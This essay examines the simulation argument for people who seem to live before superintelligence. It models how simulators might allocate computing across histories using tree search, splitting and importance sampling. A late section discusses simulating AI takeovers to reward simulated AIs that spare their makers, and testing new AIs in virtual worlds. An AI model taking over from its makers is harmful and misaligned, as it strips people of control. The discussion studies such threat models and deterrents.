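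Nobody could tell from outside which simulations contained anyone with experiences. In the discussion of *Our Reality*, one participant offered their own chronic pain as evidence that at least some of the suffering in this world is real. Another answered that this was no evidence to anyone else, since a character without experiences would make the same claim. But each of us can rule out being such a character, so only simulations that contain someone with experiences matter to a person wondering whether they are in one.

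Reasoning about the outcome might also create simulated minds. A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* found it more plausible that we are simulated after coming to think of a language model's ordinary work as something like simulation. If advanced models simulate people while answering questions, simulated minds can exist without anyone having a special motive to create them. A superintelligence that thought hard enough about how a particular researcher would react to an offer might briefly run something like that researcher. But such a mind would last only as long as the thought, and might not have time to wonder whether it lived before AGI.

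### Weighing a mind by its energy

Even if minds in efficient computers are conscious, they may count for less than ours. One reader of *Our Reality* thought that a less detailed simulation gives less "realityfluid" to the minds in it, so people like us are more likely to have physical bodies. Turchin and colleagues argue that a mind's measure, or how much it counts, depends on how many of the smallest possible computations go into it, a number they take to be proportional to the energy it uses. They support this with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky about flat creatures with some thickness. If someone slices such a creature into two thinner sheets, each sheet thinks the same thoughts. The electric charges that represent data in a computer could also be split, at least in theory. If each copy of a mind counted fully, the number of people would depend on where we imagined the cuts.

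On this view, simulated people have less weight the less energy a computer needs to run them. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A computer at the room-temperature limit of efficiency would use between 70,000 and 70 million times less to run the same mind, depending on which of Bostrom's figures for the brain is right. A million simulated histories would together outweigh the real one by about 14 to 1 at the lower end of that range, but would have only a seventieth of its weight at the upper end.

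The slicing argument shows at most that cutting a computation in two doesn't create more experience. It doesn't show that measure follows energy. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same calculation, done in the same way, needs a hundred times as much energy at 300 kelvin as at 3 kelvin. If measure followed energy, a person simulated on the warm computer would count a hundred times as much as an identical person on the cold one, which is very hard to believe.

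Reversible computing creates a similar problem. A computer that never erased information could in principle use arbitrarily little energy, and Turchin and colleagues mention that such a machine might run an endless simulation on a finite supply of it. By their measure, a person who lived forever in that simulation could count for less than someone who lived for a day in a wasteful one.

They also point out that a simulator could exploit the rule by using more energy than it needed. An AI might do this to gain control over what most observers experience, for example to make people whom a hostile AI would otherwise torment more likely to find themselves somewhere pleasant. A superintelligence that only wanted information would instead use as little energy as it could. If measure does follow energy, the simulations expected under this proposal would have some of the least measure.

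## Which years would be simulated most often?

A superintelligence that simulates whole histories doesn't have to run every part equally often. If two histories differ only in their last ten years, it can compute their shared past once and then run the last ten years separately for each. In the 2012 talk, Tallinn used this to explain why so many simulated people might live just before superintelligence.

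### Tallinn's tree search

Programmers call the procedure a tree search. The simulator divides history into stages and works backwards from the end:

1. It runs one history all the way to superintelligence and saves the state of the simulated world at the start of each stage.
2. It notes which AI resulted, goes back to the start of the last stage, changes something small and runs that stage again.
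3. When it has tried enough versions of the last stage, it goes back one stage further, makes a change there and runs forward, again trying several versions of the last stage.
4. It keeps going back until it has varied every stage it wants to vary.

Tallinn compares this to a video that Harvard scientists made of a simulated universe. The simulator makes the video once, then erases the last frame and redraws it a little differently, then does the same with the last two frames, and so on.

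Suppose a history has ten stages and the simulator follows each version of a stage with two versions of the next. It runs 2 versions of the first stage, 4 of the second, and so on up to 1,024 of the tenth, or 2,046 stages in all. Running 1,024 separate histories would take 10,240 stages. The simulator never needs more than ten saved states at a time, because it can discard a state once it has tried everything that follows from it.

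The last stage accounts for 1,024 of the 2,046 stages, which is half of all the simulated time. With k versions of each stage and m stages, the last stage's share is

k^m / (k + k^2 + … + k^m)

which is very close to (k − 1)/k when there are many stages. With ten versions of each stage, it is nine tenths.

The stages could be of any length, so it is easier to ask how long the number of histories takes to double. Call this time T. If you cut the last t years off the tree, what remains has the same shape but is only 2^(−t/T) times as large. The last t years therefore hold a share of

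1 − 2^(−t/T)

| Share of simulated time in the last… | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histories double every year | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Histories double every 10 years | 7% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Histories double every 30 years | 2% | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Separate 10,000-year histories | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The bottom row counts years, but recent years have more people in them. By Bostrom's estimate of 100 billion people who lived 50 years each, the last 30 years would contain about 4 per cent of all simulated human life even if the simulator ran every year equally often.

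The other rows assume that the tree has enough endings for its branches to contain more simulated time than its trunk, the single early history they all share. Reaching a thousand endings takes ten doublings. If the number of branches doubles every year, the branching starts only ten years before the end, and the branches add up to about 1,400 simulated years. With a 10,000-year trunk, the last ten years then make up about 13 per cent of the simulated time instead of 99.9 per cent. With a million endings and a doubling every ten years, the trunk hardly matters, and the tree takes about 14 million simulated years. A million separate histories would take 10 billion.

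Another forum writer applied the same idea to human history. A simulator would need to compute the evolution of life and humanity up to the First World War only once, and could then restart from that point, with a little random noise, as often as it liked. The writer concluded that almost all of the simulated time would fall in the decades before superintelligence. This is right if the branching starts that late. If one history in 1914 branches steadily into a million over 120 years, the number doubles every six years, and the last 30 years contain 97 per cent of the time simulated after branching begins. If the same branching were spread over 10,000 years, the number would double only every 500 years, and the last 30 years would contain about 4 per cent.

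*Our Reality* suggests that a simulator might fake most of human history instead of computing it. If every run starts 50 years before the end, with invented records and memories of everything earlier, all the simulated time falls in those 50 years and the simulator needs no tree. But the invented past has to be realistic, or the run will produce the wrong AIs. A superintelligence could base it on records of its own planet. For a species it had never met, it would have to simulate the past at least once to find out what to invent.

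### Why aren't we a second from the end?

A LessWrong commenter on Tallinn's talk objected that if the search is as efficient as possible and the number of simulated people grows exponentially until superintelligence arrives, we should expect to be a fraction of a second away from it, not years or decades.

Tallinn's audience in 2012 was at least 14 years from superintelligence, since nobody had built one by the end of 2026. In a tree where the number of histories doubles every year, only about one simulated moment in 16,000 is that far from the end. If the number doubles every second, the fraction has more than 130 million zeros after the decimal point. For at least a tenth of simulated moments to be 14 years or more from the end, the number of histories must take at least 4.2 years to double. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, the doubling time must be at least 8.4 years for a tenth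 of moments to be as far from the end as 2012.

A doubling time of five or ten years would therefore answer the objection, and there is good reason to expect one of about that length. Two simulated histories that split one second before the end will produce the same AI, because its makers have already built it. Simulating the second history takes almost no extra computing, but the simulator learns nothing from it.

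A simulator that wanted the most accurate forecast for its computing power would branch most where the outcome was still open. Let v be the part of the uncertainty about the final AI that events in a given year settle, let c be the computation needed to simulate that year, and let n be the number of histories the simulator runs through it. The uncertainty left in the forecast is the sum of v/n over all the years, and the total computation is the sum of c × n. The simulator gets the best forecast when n is proportional to

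√(v / c)

If every year takes the same computation to simulate, the number of histories doubles over a period only if the uncertainty settled per year quadruples over that period. So in a tree that doubles every T years, events in the last T years settle three quarters of the uncertainty. If the tree doubled every second, events in the final second would have to settle three quarters of the uncertainty about a civilization's AI, which is absurd. Three quarters in the final year is also hard to believe, although a very close race between laboratories might come near it. Three quarters in the final decade or the final 30 years is quite plausible, since those years could include the choice of training method, the founding of the leading laboratories and any war or treaty that delayed them.

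The last years might also take more computation to simulate because they contain so many computers. That would give the simulator a reason to branch less in those years, so the doubling time would be longer.

The simulator could also stop early. If one laboratory has an unbeatable lead and its method reliably produces a certain kind of AI, there is no need to run the remaining two years. The most heavily simulated moments would then be those just before the outcome became clear, and the simulator might skip the final months of most histories.

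So the objection rules out a tree that branches at every moment, but not one that branches only when something important is undecided. Neither tree shows how close we are to the end, because we already know roughly what stage our civilization has reached, as noted in a LessWrong analysis of Tallinn's model.

### How much can histories with the same past reveal?

The typical error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of independent runs, so four times as many runs halve the error. But histories from the same tree aren't independent, because they share a species and much of its past.

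In the earlier example, half of all species produce a raider 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, so the species accounts for 16 per cent of the variation. If a simulator runs ten species and gets a hundred endings from each, its thousand histories are only as informative as about 59 independent ones. The typical error in its estimate of how often species produce raiders is then 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a thousand independent histories.

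Biologists have done something similar with real organisms. In a long-running experiment, researchers have kept populations of bacteria evolving for tens of thousands of generations and frozen samples along the way. In one population, bacteria that had evolved to eat citrate lived alongside others that couldn't, until the others died out. To find out why, *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* started 20 new populations from generation 40,000 and 20 from generation 43,500, and let them evolve for another 500 generations. If the citrate-eaters had become too strong, the others should have died out again in many of the populations started from the later sample. The others survived in every replay, so the extinction had probably been an accident. Forty replays were enough to learn this about one population, but they couldn't show what would happen in one with a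 different past.

A simulator that wants to learn about many species therefore has to decide how many endings to simulate for each one. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a paper on predicting where random processes end up, describes how Anderson and Ehlert handled a similar choice for networks of chemical reactions in 2022. They ran each simulation to an intermediate time and continued it several times independently. They chose the time of the split and the number of continuations by balancing error against computation.

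The same method works for histories. On Bostrom's figures, simulating all the people who lived before the last 30 years takes about 23 times as much computation as simulating those who lived during them. If w is the share of the variation that is settled before the last 30 years, the best number of endings for each early history is

√( 23 × (1 − w) / w )

| Share of variation settled before the last 30 years | Best number of endings per early history | Share of simulated human-type life in the last 30 years |
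|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 16% | 11 | 32% |
| 1% | 48 | 68% |

These shares are much lower than in Tallinn's tree. If the early part of a species' history matters even moderately, the simulator will run many early histories, and most simulated people will live in them. Most of the simulated life falls in the last 30 years only if almost everything is decided late.

This calculation leaves out the evolution of the species, which the simulator may also have to run. If that made the early part take a hundred times more computation, the best number of endings in the 16 per cent case would rise from 11 to about 110. Evolution before there were people adds no human-type life, so the last 30 years would then contain 83 per cent of all the human-type life simulated. The more computation it takes to produce a new species, the more endings the simulator should run for each one, and the larger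 the share of its simulated people who will live near the end.

### Looking for rare AIs

A type of AI that arises once in a million histories could still matter a great deal if it were unusually dangerous. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of runs needed to see an event at least once grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the event's probability. If p is one in a million, a simulator needs about 3 million independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the event.

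It takes many more runs to measure how often the event happens. Engineers who estimate the risk of satellite collisions have the same difficulty, and *Increasing Determinism of All-vs-all Orbital Evolution Simulators* (2025) notes that the number of runs can become prohibitive when p is small. After N runs, the typical error as a fraction of p is

√( (1 − p) / (p × N) )

so an estimate that is good to within a tenth of the true value takes 100 million runs. One of Bostrom's planet-sized computers would need at most about 25 minutes for that many complete human histories, so a superintelligence could simply run them. But it could get nearly the same information with far fewer.

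The simulator could drop some runs and copy the rest, as in the search for histories that match the surviving records. This is called splitting, and *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains it step by step. Suppose the rare AI appears only if six things happen in turn, each with a chance of one in ten. The simulator starts 1,000 histories and drops those in which the first thing doesn't happen, which leaves about 100. It copies each of these ten times to get back to 1,000, and repeats this at each of the next four steps. After the sixth step, about 100 histories remain. To estimate the probability, it divides these 100 by the original 1,000 and by ten for each of the five rounds of copying, which gives one in a million. The typical error is about 23 per cent, provided that all the histories left at each step are equally likely to produce the rare AI. Separate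 runs would need about 18 million complete histories to match this accuracy, while splitting takes the computation of only 1,000.

The tree that splitting makes doesn't grow. The simulator always has about 1,000 histories running, so the last stage gets no more time than the first. The same paper describes fixed-effort splitting, a variant in which the simulator chooses the number of histories in advance and keeps to it. Tallinn's tree, by contrast, grows because its simulator drops no histories.

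If the simulator copied each survivor a hundred times instead of ten, the number of histories would grow tenfold at each stage, from 1,000 at the first to 100 million at the sixth, and 90 per cent of the simulated time would fall in the last stage. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) warns that too few copies make the estimate unreliable, but too many make the computation grow exponentially. A simulator searching for rare AIs as efficiently as possible would therefore avoid the growth that fills the last years with simulated people.

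### Would finely balanced moments be over-represented?

A simulator can also run some situations more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards, which is called importance sampling. If an event has probability p in reality and the simulator makes it happen with probability q, the simulator multiplies the weight of each run that contains it by p/q. Say a nuclear war occurs in one history in a thousand. The simulator could start a war in half of its runs, then count each of those as 0.002 of a run and each of the others as 1.998. Its forecast would still be right on average. But the people in half of the runs would live through a war, 500 times as often as in reality, and the small weight wouldn't make it less real to them.

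A commenter on *Our Reality* explained the idea with poker. To find out how good a poker program is, you could have it play 100 million hands, but it folds a seven and a two every time, so a few tries are enough to learn the result of that deal. You could instead play 100,000 starting deals 100 times each, then play the 10,000 deals whose results varied most 1,000 times each. Next you would find which shared cards made the results vary and concentrate on those. The first two rounds take 20 million hands, and most of the second round is spent on situations whose outcome is uncertain.

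The commenter argued that if our simulator works like this, we should live in a world that seems to depend on coincidences, especially chaotic events that had about an even chance of happening, and that this pattern should be clearer in important events than in unimportant ones. One example in the thread was the bullet that narrowly missed Donald Trump. Another participant thought that most of the variation probably comes from the species and the civilization, but some comes from chance events like this shortly before AGI.

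The effect is real but smaller than these comments suggest. If a simulator divides its runs optimally between equally common situations, each gets runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that it leads to, for example, a raider. A situation with an even chance then gets five times as many runs as one with a chance of 1 in 100, and 16 times as many as one with a chance of 1 in 1,000. An even chance matters only if it concerns what the final AI is like. A simulator has no reason to rerun an evenly balanced football match unless the result affects who builds what.

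LIMBO, a satirical 2026 post written as a laboratory's appeal for funds, argues that if simulators lose interest in a world once its fate is clear, people who want to go on existing should keep the probability of doom as close as possible to 50 per cent. The laboratory therefore works both for and against the security of the world's chip supply. But by the square-root rule, a world with a 90 per cent chance of doom would still get 60 per cent as many runs as one with a 50 per cent chance. A world would lose most of its runs only if its fate were nearly certain.

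Importance sampling doesn't always favour the last years. According to the 2016 post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, simulators would run a person's thoughts more often the more those thoughts influence the final AI. The post suggests they would be especially interested in the people who first tried to shape how AI would turn out, because those people could change the course of events, and less interested in people who merely make AI more capable, because their work has less effect on what the AI is like. If that is right, the most heavily simulated moments might be a few conversations decades before superintelligence, rather than the crowded years of the final race.

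The share of simulated time that falls in each year doesn't determine the total amount of simulated time. If a tree's branches double every ten years, about half of its simulated time falls in the last decade, whether it has a million endings or a trillion. With a million endings, the simulator runs the moment ten years before the end 500,000 times, and any moment more than two centuries before the end only once. If one civilization in 10 million builds such a tree, real people living ten years before superintelligence outnumber simulated ones by 20 to 1. If the tree has a trillion endings instead, simulated people at that point outnumber real ones by 50,000 to 1.

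## Would pre-AGI histories be a large share of all simulations?

Whether pre-AGI histories would be a large share of a superintelligence's simulations depends on what else it simulates, and on whether you count runs, computation or people. It could run a trillion histories like ours and still use almost all of its computing power for something else.

For any one motive, the number of pre-AGI histories is

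n = B × s × p / c

- B is the computation that the superintelligence spends on simulations of every kind.
- s is the share of B that goes to simulations with this motive.
- p is the part of that share that goes to the years before AGI.
- c is the computation that one pre-AGI history takes.

Summing s × p over all the motives gives the share of simulation computing that goes to pre-AGI histories. Their share of the number of simulations also depends on how much computing each of the other simulations takes.

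| Computation for each of the other simulations | Pre-AGI share of computing | Pre-AGI share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times that of a history | 0.5% | 98% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 33% |
| The same | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A hundredth | 0.5% | 0.005% |

A superintelligence that mostly simulated other mature superintelligences would be near the top of the table, since simulating one second of a planet-sized computer takes as much computation as simulating 67,000 human histories. One that mostly simulated proteins and weather would be near the bottom. The number of simulated people who seem to live before AGI is the same in every row.

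Simulations also differ enormously in how many people they contain. If Hanson's party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one guest, had a hundred people and lasted eight hours, simulating it would take about one 50-trillionth of the brain computation in all of human history. A superintelligence that divided its computing equally between parties and histories would run 50 trillion parties for every history, but the histories would contain just as much human experience. For judging whether you are simulated, the amount of experience is a better measure than the number of simulations.

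### Counting by runs

Turchin and colleagues assume that your chance of being in a certain kind of simulation is proportional to the number of times anyone runs it, and they guess how many runs each purpose would need.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Confining a new AI in a virtual world | Tens to thousands |
| An AI simulating its makers to put pressure on them | Tens to thousands |
| Simulating humans to work out what they value | A few |
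| Generating training data for new AIs | Not very many |
| Explaining an empty sky | Many |
| Exploring which AIs can arise, and frightening the hostile ones | Perhaps trillions |
| Reviving the dead | One, if it works |

The trillions of simulations are for scaring hostile AIs, as in Nelson's scheme, not for learning about them. Scaring every possible evil AI takes at least one simulation for each. Someone who only wanted to know how common evil AIs are could run far fewer.

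Turchin and colleagues also propose an "Occam's razor for simulations". Many different worlds could produce the same observations, and they expect the worlds that take the least computation to be the most numerous. For example, most people have seen a nuclear explosion only on a screen, so a simulation of their experience need not model a real one. By this rule, short simulations centred on one person should outnumber simulations of whole planets. They tentatively conclude that humanity is most likely in a low-computation, observer-centred simulation of a possible history near the arrival of superintelligence, run for science or entertainment. The other candidate is a simulation designed to have extra measure, perhaps to revive the dead.

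The rule shows how many runs are possible with a given amount of computing, but not whether anyone would run them. Simulating one person for 50 years takes a hundred-billionth of the brain computation in a full history, so a hundred billion one-person simulations could replace one history. Together they would contain as many people as the history, but they would reveal almost nothing about which AI a civilization builds, so a superintelligence that wanted to know this would have little use for them.

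Nested simulations raise the same problem. Turchin and colleagues imagine a simulated 23rd century that runs thousands of simulations of the 22nd, each of which runs thousands of the 21st. One simulated 23rd century would contain millions of simulated 21st centuries, and they think this may be why we live in the 21st. But all of these simulations run on the outermost computer, and the millions of 21st centuries together can't use more computation than the simulated 23rd century has to spare. And if the outermost simulators stop every run at AGI, the nested simulations never start.

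### How much computing would the motives take?

How much computing a superintelligence spends on a motive depends on how fast extra runs lose their value. An AI that budgets for raiders, in the earlier example, loses about 0.03/n of everything it owns to sampling error after n simulated histories. Let W be all the computation it could do in its lifetime, and assume that it can exchange territory for computing. The AI then wants to minimise

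0.03/n + n × c/W

and the best number of histories is

n = √(0.03 × W/c)

Suppose the AI owns a million average galaxies, each with 100 million stars, and runs one of Bostrom's planet-sized computers at every star for a billion years. W is then about 3 × 10^72 operations. At the upper estimate for c, the AI should run about 8 × 10^16 histories, which would take about 4 × 10^-19 of its computing. With a hundred times more computing, it would run ten times as many histories, but they would take a tenth of the share. So simulators with more computing would create more people who seem to live before AGI, while using a smaller share of their computing to do so.

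That estimate is high because it assumes the simulations have no systematic error. The other motives discussed earlier require far less.

| Purpose | Histories | Share of the AI's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rivals by a perfect method | 8 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^-19 |
| Finding the causes of a thousand past events, with gaps of one percentage point | 80 million | 4 × 10^-28 |
| Finding a trading partner's goal that appears in one history in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 × 10^-31 |
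| Forecasting rivals by a rough method | 5,000 | 2 × 10^-32 |

Even in the last row, there would be 5,000 simulated histories for each real one if every civilization produced such an AI, and still 50 if only one in a hundred did. But simulations run only to gain information would not come close to using a noticeable share of the computers.

Entertainment could make pre-AGI histories a large share of all simulations. A billion customers who each want a life in the 1990s need a billion simulations, and some will want more than one. Simulators who value the simulated lives themselves could also run very many, for example because they want as many people as possible to have pleasant lives. The paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality*, by contrast, controls thousands of galaxies and keeps most of its resources for its main goal. Pre-AGI lives would be a large share of all computing only if simulating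 them served the main goal of many superintelligences.

### Two guesses at the share

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, made a more complete model of this kind for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering. Tomasik measures experience in "sent-years". One sent-year is the experience a typical human has in a year, weighted by the complexity of their mental life. The model has three main quantities:

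- E is the experience that will exist on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the experience in all the computations an advanced civilization runs, averaged over civilizations. The average includes those that die out before they leave their planet.
- F is the fraction of N that consists of simulated planets whose inhabitants are about to spread into space. It excludes simulations with only one or a few detailed minds.

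If civilizations simulate each kind of species in proportion to how common it is, there are

F × N/E

simulated people for each real one. Tomasik puts E/N at perhaps less than 10^-30 and F at 10^-6. The figure for F is the product of two guesses. About 10^-4 of all experience will be in simulations of ancestors, and 1 per cent of that will be in the period just before a civilization spreads into space, since simulators may also be interested in the origin of life, in prehistory and in the first years after superintelligence.

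The 10^-4 is an expected value, which could reflect, for example, a 0.05 per cent chance that advanced civilizations devote a fifth of their experience to such simulations. Tomasik thinks 10^-4 is probably too high as a typical value, and allows that F could be close to 100 per cent or below 10^-15. But if N/E is 10^30, simulated people outnumber real ones by 10^24 to 1 when F is 10^-6, and by 10^15 to 1 when F is 10^-15. Real people would be the majority only if F were below 10^-30.

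These are shares of experience, and Tomasik warns that shares of computation may differ. If simulated people have more experience per operation than other programs do, they could have 10^-4 of all experience while using less than 10^-4 of all computation. If only simulated people had experience, they would make up all of N however little computation they used.

The share matters to Tomasik's question of whether to help people and animals now or try to improve the far future. If you help someone now, every simulated copy of you does the same, whereas trying to influence the far future mostly matters in base reality, because most simulations end soon. Tomasik estimates that efforts to improve the far future do more good by a factor of T × D/F. He sets T at 10,000 because future minds might have much more intense experiences, and D at a thousandth because it is hard to influence anything so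 remote. With F at 10^-6, the factor is 10 million. If most future simulations were for science, T would be closer to 1, and the factor would fall to 1 if F were a thousandth. One forum reader thought F should be much smaller than 10^-6, which would strengthen the case for the far future.

Tomasik expects short simulations to outnumber long ones, since the same computing power can run many short ones. Most companies and most programs on today's computers are also short-lived. But simulators who only wanted knowledge might run complete histories of whole universes and look up whatever part interested them. Pre-AGI years would then be a minute part of each run.

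A commenter on *Are we so good to simulate?* made a similar guess. They expect simulations for science and acausal trade to make up more than 1/100,000 of all measure. They think perhaps half of that, or about 1/200,000 of all measure, matches our rough situation, in which superintelligence seems close and people's decisions seem to affect what happens. They also expect civilizations to simulate their own AI transitions, because these are such a memorable part of their history, but think these simulations might make up less than 10^-12 of all measure.

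What these shares imply depends on how many minds there will be. The next table assumes that 100 billion people live before AGI in each civilization and weights every mind equally.

| Average number of minds per civilization | Simulated people per real one, at a share of 1/200,000 | Simulated people per real one, at a share of 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| 10^20 | 5,000 | 0.001 |
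| 10^30 | 5 × 10^13 | 10 million |

With 10^20 minds, simulations for science and trade would be enough for simulated people to far outnumber real people, while ancestor simulations would make little difference to the ratio. With 10^30 minds, either kind would be enough. In every case, nearly all minds know that they live after AGI.

The commenter is "very unconfident" in the first figure and says that uncertainty about the whole model dominates. The two shares differ by a factor of 5 million, but either could be wrong by more than that, so the gap doesn't show that ancestor simulations can be ignored.

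### Are most minds right about where they are?

The post's author argues for the other side. The author thinks that, on average, minds that correctly believe they are in a given place in the universe outnumber minds that wrongly believe it by at least a thousand to one. Running a brain takes about the same resources whether or not someone is deceiving it, and the author sees no reason for a future civilization to devote radically more resources to deceived minds than to minds in touch with the real world. The author also thinks a civilization will do only a few of the astronomically many things it could do with little computing.

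In one reply, a trillion people live before simulations are possible. Over the next few thousand years, their civilization creates 10^18 virtual minds and puts one in 10,000 of them into ancestor simulations. The resulting 10^14 simulated people outnumber the real ones a hundred to one, so 99 per cent of people who believe they live before such simulations are wrong, even though almost all virtual minds know they are virtual.

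Both sides can be right, because the thousand-to-one ratio of correct to mistaken minds is an average over all periods. Suppose a civilization has 10^20 minds, and one in a thousand is wrong about when it lives. If the 10^17 mistaken minds are spread across periods in the same proportions as the correct ones, then among the minds that believe they live in any given period, about a thousand are right for each one that is wrong. But if all the mistaken minds believe they live before AGI, when only 100 billion people ever really lived, they outnumber those people by a million to one. A superintelligence that wants to learn about AI transitions would make its deceived minds believe this, and it has much less reason to deceive anyone into thinking they live a billion years later.

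Another commenter argued that our world is more likely than most to be simulated. If the simulators are our descendants, the commenter said, they will find us extremely interesting, just as we put enormous effort into modelling our own past. If they are strangers who picked our world out of countless possible ones, something about it must have made it worth simulating, even if we can't tell what. The first argument is reasonable, but the second assumes that someone picked our world, which is what it needs to show.

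Someone else in the thread offered an analogy that supports the author's view. If Windows 95 had been conscious when computers could already run one operating system inside another, it might have noticed how fast computers were improving and concluded that it was almost certainly running on a later machine that was imitating an old one. Most copies would have been wrong, because they ran on ordinary computers and people have since lost interest in running Windows 95. Software can therefore have few imitations even when imitating it takes almost no computing. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because people ran tens of millions of real copies of Windows 95, whereas simulated histories need to outnumber only one real history.

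The point about resources is stronger against some versions of the simulation argument than others. Bostrom defined f_sim as the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who are simulated, and a great many such people, some of them robots, may live in the real world after AGI. Simulated people would have to outnumber them too, and a civilization might spend far more on its own citizens than on simulations. This difficulty disappears if you count only people who seem to live before AGI.

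### Do they need to outnumber other simulated minds?

Lermen thinks Bostrom's argument tacitly requires future civilizations to run many more ancestor simulations than any other simulations of intelligent, sentient beings, because otherwise we would more likely be in one of the others. Many simulated worlds would look simulated. For example, they might have no history before a certain date, or a simulator whom everyone can see. Lermen takes our world's coherent past, which goes back to the Big Bang, as evidence that it isn't simulated.

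Suppose there is one real history, 100 simulated histories that look real, and a million simulated worlds that don't. Before you look around, the odds that you are simulated are about a million to one. Once you see that your world looks real, you can rule out the million, and the odds fall to 100 to one. Lermen is right that the world's appearance is evidence against being simulated, but in this example you are still probably simulated, even though only about one in 10,000 simulations looks real.

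Lermen's condition does follow if you instead start with an even chance that your world is simulated, before considering whether it looks real. If only one simulated world in 10,000 looks real, then seeing that your world looks real reduces that chance to about 0.01 per cent. The chance would stay anywhere near a half only if most simulated worlds looked real.

The two calculations differ in where the initial odds come from. Someone who takes simulations seriously because of the number of simulated people has to start from a million to one, the odds that count gives. Someone who only has a hunch that the world might be simulated can start from even odds, and for them the condition matters.

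The writer who suggested that civilizations should simulate one another's turning points to trade with them finds it strange to be alive at the turning point of history, when nearly everyone will live later. Such simulations would remove the strangeness only if the minds in them made up a significant proportion of all future minds. Otherwise, it would still be strange to be in one of them rather than in the actual future.

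If there were 10^20 minds in total and 100 billion people lived before AGI, only one mind in a billion would really live that early. If simulations of our situation contained one in 200,000 of all minds, 5,000 times as many minds would seem to live before AGI as really did, but they would still be a tiny minority. For one mind in ten to seem to live before AGI, a tenth of all minds would have to be in such simulations, far more than superintelligences would need to learn which goals to trade on.

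Requiring pre-AGI histories to be a large share of all simulations is a demanding condition that serves a demanding purpose. Simulated people can outnumber real ones among those who seem to live before AGI without meeting it, since that takes only a minute share of a large future.

### What else would fill the computers?

Tomasik mentions that simulators would also be interested in the origin of life and the years just after superintelligence. Simulations of the origin of life involve no people, but simulations of the years after superintelligence could use a large share of the simulators' computing power, since they include new computers that may do more computation than all human brains combined.

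Saad, writing for the Sentience Institute, expects future simulation technology to create catastrophic risks but also to offer ways of reducing them. One way is to test a new AI in a virtual world before releasing it. The test needs to simulate only as much of the world as the AI can examine, and it might include a few engineers and users who believe they live at the start of the AI age. Such tests would add many simulations to the total but few simulated people.

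Simulations run for entertainment would add more simulated people, though many of them might not live through anything like real history. One forum writer notes that players of *The Sims*, a game about running a household, enjoy interfering, and expects humans who could simulate their ancestors to do the same. If so, many simulated people would live in worlds where strange things happen. The writer adds that histories run by AIs for research could outnumber these worlds, and that researchers have good reason not to interfere. So even if entertainment simulations used more computing, they could contain a small share of the simulated lives that look like ours.

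The purpose of some simulations would be to influence an AI's choices. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* discusses a version of Nelson's scheme in which civilizations that keep control of their own AI simulate AI takeovers and reward each simulated AI that spares its makers.

This wouldn't take many simulations. One participant supposed that evolved species keep control half of the time and that each species that does runs two of these simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, and a young AI that knows only this should think that the chance it is simulated is two thirds. If a simulated AI gets ten real planets for sparing one simulated planet, and a real AI loses the planet it spares, an AI that cares equally about all planets should spare the planet whenever there is more than one simulated takeover for every ten real ones.

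These simulations would compete with research for computing power, but they would increase the number of people who wrongly believe they live before AGI. Another forum writer pointed out that such a simulation would have to be accurate and show no sign of interference until the AI appeared. The people inside could not tell it apart from a transition simulation run to learn what happens.

### The entropy objection

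A critic in the same thread argued that an AI could be nearly certain it wasn't in one of these simulations unless the simulators ran exponentially many histories. If simulators choose each history at random from 2^N equally likely ones, a distribution with N bits of entropy, any particular history has only a 2^-N chance of coming up in a given run. The critic concluded that an AI should multiply the probability that it is simulated by 2^-N.

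The critic illustrated this with gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out. Anyone can make up an arrangement of particles that looks like the gas an hour later, but if you ran time backwards from it, the particles would almost never return to the corner. Similarly, simulators can easily make up a plausible planet, but physics would almost never produce that planet from the Big Bang. To match the real distribution, they would have to start their simulation close to the Big Bang.

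The participant with the two-thirds example replied that the AI has the same difficulty as the simulators. It observes the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. It can't calculate how likely physics was to produce these details, so they are equally surprising whether the AI is real or simulated, and the chance that it is simulated stays at two thirds. The critic answered that a mind is entitled to assume its observations have a simple explanation, and so that it probably lives in an orderly world descended from the Big Bang. Each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of three judges.

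A small example shows what they disagree about. Suppose physics produces eight possible histories equally often, which is 3 bits of entropy. The simulators don't know which eight, so they choose evenly from 1,024 histories that include them, which is 10 bits. Each of the eight then makes up 1/8 of real histories but only 1/1,024 of simulated ones, so the penalty for being simulated is a factor of 128, or 2^7. The exponent is the 7 bits by which the simulators' distribution is wider than the real one. If the two distributions matched, there would be no penalty.

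Suppose the simulators run 1,000 histories for each real one, and about eight of the 1,000 are histories that physics could produce. An observer who could tell that physics could produce their own history should put the odds that they are simulated at about eight to one, while an observer who couldn't tell should put them at 1,000 to one. Humans can't tell, since nobody can calculate which planets and species the Big Bang was likely to lead to. A new superintelligence might be somewhere in between.

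The objection doesn't reduce the share of all simulations that are pre-AGI histories. Each possible history has a small chance of being the one a given run produces, but these chances add up to one because every run produces some history. In the example, there are 1,000 simulated histories full of people for each real one, whichever histories the simulators happen to run.

The critic's objection does count against anyone who wants to bargain with one particular AI. The critic pictured a real AI that sees distant civilizations offering many things that AIs might like, though it wants only an exponentially small fraction of them. But a simulator that wants to know how common each kind of AI is doesn't need to find any particular one.

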